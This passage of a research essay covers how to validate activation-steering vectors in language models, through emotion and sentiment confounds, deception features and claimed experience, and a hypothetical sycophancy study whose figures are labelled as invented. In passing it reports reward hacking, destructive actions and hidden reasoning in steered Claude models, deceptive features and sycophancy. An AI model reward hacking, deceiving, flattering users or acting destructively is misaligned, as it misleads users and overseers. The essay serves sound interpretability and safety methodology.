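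Removing all seven emotion dimensions lowered the models' accuracy at classifying tweets as positive or negative by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.5 points. The comparison isn't a fair test of whether the models rely on emotion, because removing the emotion dimensions disturbed the activations much more. In the larger model, it changed 8.1% of the activation's squared length, while removing the random dimensions changed only 0.35%.

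Khan and colleagues therefore scaled down the emotion removal for each tweet until it changed the activation only as much as the random removal did, and repeated this with 50 random subspaces. The emotion removal then lowered the score by 2.4 points more than the random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, but only the smaller model's difference was significant under a stricter method. On a set of film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction.

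Matching the amount of change makes the result more credible but also changes what it measures. The result shows that the emotion directions matter more than random ones for the same amount of change. A small loss doesn't mean that emotion matters little, because a scaled-down removal leaves most of the emotion component in place.

The result also doesn't show that emotion in particular matters. The seven dimensions contained 41–67% of the squared length of a sentiment direction built directly from positive and negative texts, whereas seven random dimensions would contain less than 1%. Removing the seven dimensions therefore removed much of the sentiment direction, which is enough to explain a loss of accuracy on a sentiment task. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

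Their steering experiments support the same conclusion. They built a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four negative emotions from that of the four positive ones. In the larger model, adding or subtracting this direction at the highest strength shifted the preference for "positive" over "negative" on tweets by 0.28 logits, less than the 0.59 from the strongest of 50 random directions. After they removed the pattern that dominates neutral text, the valence direction produced a shift of 1.21 logits, larger than that of all 50 random directions (p ≈ 0.02 by the rank test). But the direct sentiment direction produced a shift of 1.31 logits and was the strongest in every comparison.

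Sentiment classification requires only sentiment, so it is a poor test of whether emotion vectors carry anything more. The finding is also weak evidence about reward hacking in Claude, a far larger model. A better test would split each emotion vector into a part along the sentiment direction and a part perpendicular to it, then steer with each part separately, scaled to the same length. If the sentiment part alone reproduces the effect on reward hacking, "desperation" or "fear" is too specific a name for the cause. If the perpendicular part produces most of the effect, and the perpendicular parts of other negative emotion vectors don't, that is some evidence for the specific name.

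akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning* reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of the model, steering towards peaceful and relaxed states reduced deliberation in its reasoning and increased destructive actions. This suggests that the effect of emotion vectors isn't simply that bad feelings cause bad behaviour. Calm may shorten deliberation, which then lets the model act rashly. But the vector might also affect the action directly, with the shorter reasoning as a side effect.

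This mediator is easier to control than most because the deliberation appears as text. A researcher can copy full-length reasoning from an unsteered run into the steered run and leave the vector on while the model chooses its action. If the rate of destructive actions returns to normal, the change probably came through the reasoning. If the rate stays high, the vector must also affect the actions in some other way. In the reverse experiment, the researcher gives an unsteered model the short reasoning from a steered run to test whether the text alone is enough to raise the rate.

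### Deception features and reports of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted models to keep attending to their own processing, then asked about any subjective experience. In Llama 3.3 70B, they also steered with sparse-autoencoder features whose labels concern deception and role-play. The model claimed subjective experience in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them.

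If the features control deception, the result suggests that the model's usual denials of experience are dishonest. To support this reading, Berg and colleagues tested the same features on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The model answered more truthfully with the features suppressed than with them amplified in nearly every category of question. This test qualifies as a manipulation check because it is separate from the outcome and covers an unrelated subject. The finding makes it less likely that the features affect only talk about consciousness.

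But TruthfulQA measures truth rather than honesty, and a model that repeats a misconception may just be wrong. Suppressing the features could improve its score by making it less likely to imitate popular writing, without changing any tendency to deceive. Without an unsteered run, comparing suppression with amplification also can't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification made it less so.

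The features may also do different things on different questions. Llama's training as an assistant probably taught it how to describe itself, and suppressing role-play features might weaken that training's influence, so that the model writes about itself as people do. Berg and colleagues tested a broader version of this objection by steering the same features on other topics that safety training discourages, such as violence, and found no systematic effect. This is good evidence against a general loosening of trained restraints, but it doesn't rule out an effect limited to self-description.

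A researcher could test this rival explanation by keeping the same prompt and suppressing the same features, then asking the model questions about itself with known answers, such as whether it has hands, a childhood or a favourite food. If it claims to have these too, the features probably control how human its self-description is. If it correctly denies having them but still claims experience, that explanation becomes much weaker.

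Researchers could calibrate the deception label using existing models that were trained to conceal a particular piece of knowledge. They could suppress the features in such a model and check whether it reveals that knowledge. They should also ask about facts the model was never taught, since suppression that makes it say "yes" more readily would also make it falsely claim to know those facts.

Passing all of these tests would show only that the model had become more honest. An honest report matches the model's representation of itself, which could be wrong, for instance because it derives from what people have written about their own minds. Researchers can test for honesty using a model trained with a known secret, but they can't test whether honest reports of experience are true, because nobody knows how to train a model with a known experience.

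## What would an adequate check look like in practice?

No single measurement can support a claim such as "we reduced sycophancy, and the model corrected its users more often". An adequate check combines several tests, and researchers have to plan them in advance, because it is easy to explain away an awkward result after seeing it. One workable order is:

1. Define the target concept and its neighbours.
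2. Write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts.
3. Build the vector and validate it in a pilot, on data kept apart from the main test.
4. Fix the layer, the steering strength and the criteria for passing.
5. Run the independent checks on new data, with re-encoded answers, neighbouring concepts and control vectors.
6. Measure the outcome in separate runs.
7. Report the results for each input, including the failures.

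Suppose a team wants to claim that reducing sycophancy makes a model point out more flaws in users' business plans. The team's figures below are hypothetical.

### Defining sycophancy and its rivals

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several things. The judge prompt of Yang and colleagues uses a single score from 0 to 100 to cover agreeing with wrong claims, flattering mediocre work, validating bad plans, mirroring the user's opinion and giving in to pressure. A vector that only reduced flattery could lower that score. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a rating scale, developed over four studies, with three facets. One facet, excitement, is associated with positive perceptions of the model, while another, obsequiousness, is not. A vector could therefore lower the total score by removing enthusiasm that people like, without making the model less obsequious.

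The team chooses a narrow definition. A model is sycophantic to the extent that it moves towards a user's opinion when the user gives no evidence for it:

deference = (how often the model picks an answer when the user favours it) − (how often it picks that answer when the user states no view)

The subtraction removes preferences that have nothing to do with the user. For example, Buchan's model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite statement about as often, which suggests a preference for books rather than deference to the user.

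Warmth, confidence and general disagreement are the obvious concepts close to sycophancy. Warmth matters most because *The Social Sycophancy Scale* also links sycophancy to empathy. The team can't assume a change in warmth would be harmless, or even guess the direction of its effect, because *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that the effects of warmth vary with the task, the model and the method used to produce it.

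Buchan listed three hypotheses that would all lower agreement with a user's opinions. A vector specific to sycophancy should leave agreement with true statements alone. A vector for uniform disagreement should lower both kinds of agreement equally. A vector for general agreement could also lower both by different amounts, if one kind is easier to shift. The team writes similar predictions for its own rivals:

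- If the vector favours an option letter, its effect will shrink or reverse when the options swap places.
- If it makes the model contrary, the model will do worse when the user is right than when the user says nothing.
- If coldness produces the extra criticism, a vector for coldness alone will produce it too.
- If doubt produces it, so will a vector for doubt.

The second prediction needs care because the team should expect even a good vector to reduce agreement with correct users somewhat. Suppose the model finds the right answer 80% of the time by itself and 95% of the time when the user supports that answer. Without deference, its accuracy would fall to 80%. Only a fall below that would suggest contrariness.

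### The pilot

The team divides its questions into three sets, one for building the vector, one for the pilot and one for the main test. Xu and Sun did the same with their vectors for ethical frameworks. They built the vectors from 64 situations, made their design choices on four others, and tested on eight more.

A pilot should test the measures as well as the vector. Han and Lee recommend a check whose reliability is already known, or at least measured. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) required the judge model in *SteerCheck*, their audit of vectors meant to reduce sycophancy, to score at least 0.80 against human ratings, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.56, so they based their main conclusions about free answers on the human ratings alone.

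The measure also has to respond when the concept really changes. Xu and Sun tested this with written instructions, and their scores responded as expected. When the team tells its model to ignore the user's opinion, deference falls from 40 points to 15. The instruction only has to reduce sycophancy enough for the measure to detect it. It doesn't have to remove sycophancy entirely, and *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reports that prompting doesn't reliably do that.

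Pilots can also mislead. In *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*, Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues warn against "manipulation hacking", which means adjusting a manipulation until it produces a large effect without documenting the versions that failed. They add that too much tuning can narrow the construct or make the purpose of the study obvious. Manipulation hacking is easy with steering because another vector takes minutes to build, so the team keeps a record of every vector, layer and strength it tries.

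It then fixes layer 15 and α = 2. *Playing Devil's Advocate* also chose its steering strengths on separate data, and so avoided strengths at which one model's output broke down.

The criteria for side effects must include a margin below which a change counts as negligible. Xu and Sun set theirs at 1/12 of the scale, or half a point on their scoring rubric. They counted two framework vectors as interchangeable only if the upper confidence bound on the difference was below this margin. All 18 combinations of model, recipe and strength in their main experiment met this criterion.

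### The main test

The table shows invented results for the team on new two-option questions. The original benchmark always listed the user's answer as option A. The figures in each row are averages over both option orders unless the row names one.

| Measure | Criterion set in advance | Without the vector | With the vector | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer chosen when the user favours it, original order | Falls by at least 10 points | 60% | 30% | Yes |
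| The same, options swapped | Falls by at least 10 points | 60% | 46% | Yes |
| Wrong answer chosen when the user states no view | None; needed to calculate deference | 20% | 16% | – |
| Deference to wrong users | Falls by at least 10 points | 40 points | 22 points | Yes |
| Right answer chosen when the user favours it | Stays above accuracy when the user states no view | 95% | 89% (against 84%) | Yes |
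| Deference to wrong users in free text | Falls by at least 10 points | 36 points | 20 points | Yes |
| Warmth, rated blind from 1 to 7 | Changes by less than 0.3 | 5.4 | 4.6 | No |
| Answers given without hedging | Changes by less than 5 points | 70% | 58% | No |

The best estimate is that the vector reduced deference by 18 points, three fifths of the 30-point fall in the first row. Averaged over both orders of the options, the fall is 22 points, so the letter accounts for 8 points if the effects add. Another 4 points appear even when the user says nothing, so they can't be a loss of deference. A paper that used only the first row would report that the vector had halved sycophancy.

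Luo and colleagues found that the choice of measure can matter even more with real models. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right, and scored the answers in two ways. The steering vector improved the score for wrong users in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but it lowered the score for correct users in every combination except Qwen with one of the methods. When people rated free answers instead, the ranking of the two models reversed. Steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact to wrong users 17 points more often, with no sign of a loss for correct users, while Qwen's gain was under 2 points.

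The team next compares its vector with 19 label-shuffled controls, at strengths that do equal damage to ordinary text. The real vector lowers deference by 18 points and the strongest control lowers it by 7, which gives p = 0.05 by the rank test.

If a shuffled control had beaten the vector, the team would have needed to know how similar the two were. Luo and colleagues built 320 controls for Qwen by randomly reversing the pairs of examples behind the vector. About a quarter of these had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. The four that moved the score more than the original all had similarities above 0.8. A control this similar to the vector can't show that the vector's direction is unimportant. Researchers can calculate these similarities without running the model again, so they should publish them with the results.

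### The outcome and the claim that survives

The outcome test uses separate runs and new business plans, each with one serious planted flaw. Steering raises the share of answers that point out the flaw from 35% to 55%. On other plans, with no serious flaw, false warnings rise only from 8% to 10%, so the model hasn't simply become more critical of everything.

But results for the neighbouring vectors suggest that coldness may explain part of the gain. A coldness vector, scaled to lower warmth by the same 0.8 points, raises the share of flaws found by 9 points, although it lowers deference by only 1 point. A doubt vector, scaled to match the loss of confidence, raises the share by 1 point. If the effects add, coldness could account for 9 of the 20 extra points, and doubt for 1.

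The team also publishes the effect on each question. Deference fell on 64% of the questions, stayed about the same on 24% and rose on 12%. A developer needs to know if, for example, many of the questions where it rose are about medicine. The report lists two earlier vectors that failed in the pilot.

The evidence doesn't support the original claim that reducing sycophancy made the model find 20 points more flaws. A narrower claim survives:

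> At layer 15 and α = 2, this vector made the model defer less to unsupported opinions, in both two-option and free-text answers. It also made the model colder and less confident. The steered model pointed out more flaws in business plans, and lower warmth may explain part of that increase.

To recover more of the original claim, the team could build a vector that lowers deference but not warmth, then repeat the main test on new questions. It would also have to block the fall in deference without removing the vector, and see whether the extra warnings disappear.

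### Two published sets of recommendations

In *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, Chester and Lasko recommend that psychologists standardise a manipulation's procedure and validate the manipulation before using it, with checks that are themselves validated. They also recommend estimating how large the effect is, how long it lasts, and how the manipulation affects related constructs.

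The advice about duration is a useful addition to the seven steps, because steering can weaken or strengthen over a long answer, particularly if the model reacts to its own text. The team should therefore measure deference late in a conversation as well as at the start. Standardisation is much easier for steering than for psychology, since another laboratory can download a vector and apply it at the same layer, tokens and strength, but can't easily copy a stern experimenter's manner. Because Chester and Lasko were writing about experiments on people, their recommendations don't cover steering that pushes the model towards particular words, or the choice of control vectors.

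Yuan and Vlachos do cover the push towards particular words, with a five-point checklist:

1. Apply the vector to tasks that the model already gets right at least 95% of the time, and confirm that accuracy doesn't collapse.
2. Report results both when the vector acts only on the cases it was built for and when it acts on everything.
3. Compare how often each answer label appears before and after steering.
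4. Compare the vector with a constant added directly to the label's logit.
5. Report the cosine similarity between the vector and the directions for the labels in the output matrix.

A researcher can follow these specific instructions in an afternoon, and doing so would have exposed the vector that turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". The second point is easy to overlook. A vector can appear to have no side effects because the researchers switched it off wherever side effects might occur.

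But all five points on the checklist concern label bias. A vector that made a model colder could satisfy all of them, because the checklist includes no definition of the concept, no neighbouring concepts and no independent check. Yuan and Vlachos still propose calling an intervention a "generalized reasoning circuit repair" if accuracy on the easy tasks stays at 95% or more. Passing rules out only one kind of failure, so it is much weaker evidence than that phrase implies.

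The fixed threshold can also reject a good vector, so it can't replace working out what the concept itself should change. In the invented example, accuracy with correct users falls from 95% to 89%, and every new error contradicts the user. This drop is expected if the model defers less, because it had been getting some of those answers right only with the user's help. Someone applying the checklist mechanically would take the drop as a sign of bias towards disagreement.

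### How much checking does each use need?

A developer can use the vector to make an assistant less deferential without knowing why it works, but a researcher who makes a claim about the model's mechanism needs to know why.

| Evidence | Deployed control | "The vector changes this concept" | "This concept causes the behaviour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed on separate data | Required | Required | Required |
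| Side effects, with results for each input | Required | Required | Required |
| Outcome tests on realistic prompts | Required | Optional | Required |
| Re-encoded answers | Only for formats that users will meet | Required | Required |
| Independent check of the concept | Only if the output can't reveal success | Required | Required |
| Neighbouring and control vectors | Optional | Required | Required |
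| Blocking the concept | Not needed | Not needed | Required |

The developer could reasonably deploy the invented vector if users accept a colder assistant and a prompt can't achieve the same goal better. A vector meant to make a model honest, or unaware that it is being tested, would need an independent check even in deployment.

Researchers also need evidence to conclude that a vector is not specific. Luo and colleagues recommend first inserting directions of known similarity to the vector and measuring how strong the similarity must be for the test to detect it. Otherwise, a weak test could make every vector look nonspecific.

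### Objections

The protocol is less expensive than it looks. One steering vector, 19 shuffled controls, two neighbouring vectors and an unsteered run make 23 conditions. Testing each on 200 questions in two orders, with a user who is wrong, right or silent, takes 23 × 200 × 2 × 3 = 27,600 short answers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports a broader experiment, which measured how steering each behaviour changed every other one. Human ratings cost more, but a team needs them only to validate the judge, or to replace it if it fails.

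Adding tests also makes a good vector more likely to fail at least one. Fayant and colleagues point out that an experiment with several measures is less likely to produce significant results on all of them. If a good vector has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. One failure should therefore narrow the claim, as it did for the invented team, rather than end the project. In Luo and colleagues' audit, a vector for continuing English text in French did pass every required test in two model families, though these passes were sensitive to small departures from the statistical assumptions.

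To answer the objection that nobody agrees on what honesty, fear or sycophancy means in a language model, a team only has to state which definition it used and limit its claim to that definition. If the vector also reduces flattery and capitulation under pressure, the word "sycophancy" becomes easier to defend. If no definition yields a clear prediction, researchers can name the vector after how they built it, such as "the vector from frightened stories". Xu and Sun note that such a name describes an operation and doesn't establish construct validity.

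The right response is less clear if the model itself doesn't separate the concepts. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. The persistence vector changed persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and autonomy by 1.29. The paper concludes that all five vectors act on a shared disposition towards agency. If so, the discriminant test has shown that the model doesn't separate these traits, and "agency" is a better name for what the vectors change.

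But a failed discriminant test doesn't establish this by itself. The autonomy vector mostly made the model run code and search the web, while the tool-use vector made it search the web almost exclusively, so the vectors weren't equivalent. Xu and Sun's results show why it helps to test written instructions too. Their framework vectors were interchangeable, but written instructions clearly separated the same two frameworks, so the models could distinguish them and the problem was in the vectors. The same method also produced distinct vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. If neither instructions nor vectors can separate two concepts, the model may well not distinguish them, although the measure could also be too crude.

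The last objection is that a checklist can become a ritual. Fayant and colleagues call the manipulation check a "totem of experimental rigor", and completing seven steps could give researchers more unearned confidence than completing one. In *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, Fiedler and colleagues argue that checks encourage clever research design and better theories. That seems right when researchers derive the tests from the rival explanations they listed, but much less likely when they copy the tests from the last paper. A useful safeguard is to state in advance which result would make the team give up its claim, because the checks are a formality if no result would.

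Fayant and colleagues also object that nobody can think of every alternative explanation, let alone measure each one. No protocol can solve that, but if the team publishes its vector, prompts and settings, a critic who thinks of another explanation can test it by applying exactly the same manipulation to the same model, which was not possible with Schachter's experiments.
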